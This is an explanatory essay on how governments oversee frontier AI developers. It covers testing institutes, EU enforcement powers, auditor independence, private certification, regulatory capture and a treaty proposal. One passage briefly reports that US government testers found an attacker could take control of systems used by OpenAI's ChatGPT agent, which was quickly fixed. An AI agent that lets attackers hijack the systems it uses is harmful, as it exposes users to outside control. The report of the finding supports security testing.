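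Some governments have begun to test models themselves. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Its smaller American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In late 2024 the two bodies tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, looking for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology.

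Government testers can find faults a developer has missed. In 2025 CAISI discovered that an attacker could take control of systems OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was using, and OpenAI fixed the fault within one working day. But neither institute began with the power to demand a model or stop its release. A body that needs companies' consent to test has to stay on good terms with them, which may make it reluctant to publish damaging results.

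| | Access to models | Power over releases | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Set up to rely on developers' consent | None | Government |
| US CAISI | Set up to rely on developers' consent | None | Government |
| European Commission | Can demand information and test models | Can restrict or withdraw a model | EU budget |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | State law requires audits | None | The developer |

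The European Commission has had much stronger powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, and if these do not settle whether a company is complying, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to dangers. The Commission can order a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion could owe $900 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

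The Commission still needs enough specialists to use those powers. Its AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, and many of them worked on other things, such as promoting AI in Europe. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a sequence in which a government passes a rule, companies comply or evade it, and the government decides whether to pursue the evaders. If it lacks the technical capacity to pursue them, companies that comply bear a cost that evaders avoid, and a company that supported the rule might regret it.

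Lancieri and colleagues also say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and that Mistral partly captured European policy. The claim about Mistral is hard to establish. Mistral lobbied heavily, but the French government had its own reasons for wanting a national AI champion.

### Auditors and private regulators

Audits let a government draw on outside expertise without hiring the experts. But an auditor who depends on the developer for work has a reason to be lenient.

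Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants breaking the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited cut pollution. AI safety is harder to measure than air pollution, so an auditor has more room to be generous. Illinois would be wise to have someone other than the developer choose the auditor, even if the developer pays.

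Dean Ball would go further and delegate much of the regulator's job. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers who meet a higher standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. The first version of California's SB 813 contained a similar bargain.

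Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. Models change almost weekly, and rules written for one kind of model can miss the next. He would therefore regulate the company as a whole, including its research practices and the models it uses internally. Several private bodies could try different methods of oversight, and nobody would have to decide in advance which was best.

Competition between certifiers could also lower standards, since developers would prefer the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could choose among credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Ball includes safeguards against falling standards. But officials could notice that a certifier had become lax only if they had some of the expertise that private regulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

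Delegating to the regulated company is even riskier. American aviation officials let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed the arrangement in part. Ball's private bodies would at least be separate from the developers.

The legal protection might also leave a person harmed by the misuse of a certified model with nobody to sue except a criminal with no money. Supporters can answer that a strict certifier would prevent more harm than lawsuits do, which is possible but untested for AI.

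### Putting rivals' knowledge to use

**Evidence from competing firms.** A regulator could ask several developers the same technical questions and let each comment on the others' answers. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that even an unsophisticated decision-maker can learn the truth from interested parties if their interests conflict strongly enough and their claims can be verified. Each party then reveals what the others leave out. The result is mathematical, and AI developers don't always meet its conditions. For example, they may disagree about audits but share an interest in playing down the dangers of using AI to build better AI.

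In a small trial in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models and published the results, including unflattering ones. Vipra and Korinek had warned that companies evaluating one another might agree to be lenient, so a government would want its own testers to repeat some of the tests.

Regulators seem to value this kind of information. In a survey, 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency prized public comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Tran and colleagues, who cite the survey, also report a study of 854 federal rules in which agencies made no related change to the binding text about two thirds of the times they cited a comment. Agencies can apparently consider what companies tell them without always doing what they ask.

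**Users and suppliers.** Governments can consult business customers, who know how models fail in ordinary work, and cloud providers, who know how much computing power developers use. The ozone case shows why customers are worth consulting. Electronics companies found replacements for a chemical they used, though its producers had called it very hard to replace. Cloud providers are less independent of developers, because developers are such large customers of theirs.

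Members of the public have more trouble being heard. Daniel Schwarcz, a legal scholar whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that programmes giving consumers a formal voice in regulation work better when the representatives have a clear common purpose, expertise and public legitimacy. Another contributor, Susan Webb Yackee, found that state and local officials can counterbalance business when they comment on federal transport rules. Her finding is an argument for asking states for evidence on AI even if Congress overrides some of their laws.

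A firm's early voluntary policy can become the starting point for law. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for increasingly capable models, were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. A government can reduce any one firm's influence by having independent experts draft the standard after hearing from competing firms, as the EU did with its Code of Practice. Most leading developers signed the code, which suggests that a standard can win wide acceptance even if no single firm controls it. It is too early to say whether the code has made models safer.

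The best evidence that in-house expertise helps agencies stay independent of industry comes from American health agencies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three of them with the federal firearms bureau and found that the health agencies had kept more independence from the industries they regulated. He attributed this partly to their own scientific staff and partly to their alliances with many different groups. But the firearms bureau also has to deal with politically powerful gun owners, among other differences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise.

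**Scheduled reviews.** If a government promises to review a rule, a company that gets a favourable clause has to defend it again later. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that this makes capture more expensive. The ozone treaty became much stricter through repeated revision. But a review also gives opponents another chance to weaken the rule, and American supermarkets used the reopening of the HFC rules in 2026 to win looser limits.

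AI rules need reviews anyway because size thresholds go out of date. Ball worries that smaller companies will cross a fixed threshold as training gets cheaper. A fixed threshold can also miss capable models. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years and fall outside a law that covers only models above 10²⁶.

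### Will governments lose the ability to act?

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI even if they later decide they must. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to developing more advanced AI. He analyses a treaty that would ban training above a certain amount of computing power and require inspectors to monitor data centres.

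Barnett lists the growing influence of AI companies among 15 developments that he thinks could make such a treaty harder to achieve. Their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and they stand to gain enormously from building it. The companies could also use their own models to sway public opinion. Barnett cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics of the industry.

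However, he classes company influence as reversible, and most of his other 14 pathways have little to do with companies' wealth. He considers it almost impossible to undo advances in training efficiency or the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. His paper therefore gives only limited support to the idea that wealth alone will put AI companies beyond government control.

For ordinary safety rules, a more immediate problem may be that rich companies can hire the officials who understand the subject. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected whoever wrote the first AI rules to be in great demand, and thought that movement between government and industry might become as common as it is in defence. Better pay and long-term careers in public service would help, though no government is likely to match what a leading developer can offer.

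Barnett recommends that governments start by requiring developers to report their models' abilities and safety incidents, and by protecting employees who speak out. He also suggests placing inspectors permanently inside AI companies, as is done at American nuclear power plants. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit outside evaluators. A law could let the government choose those evaluators and stop a company from sending them away.
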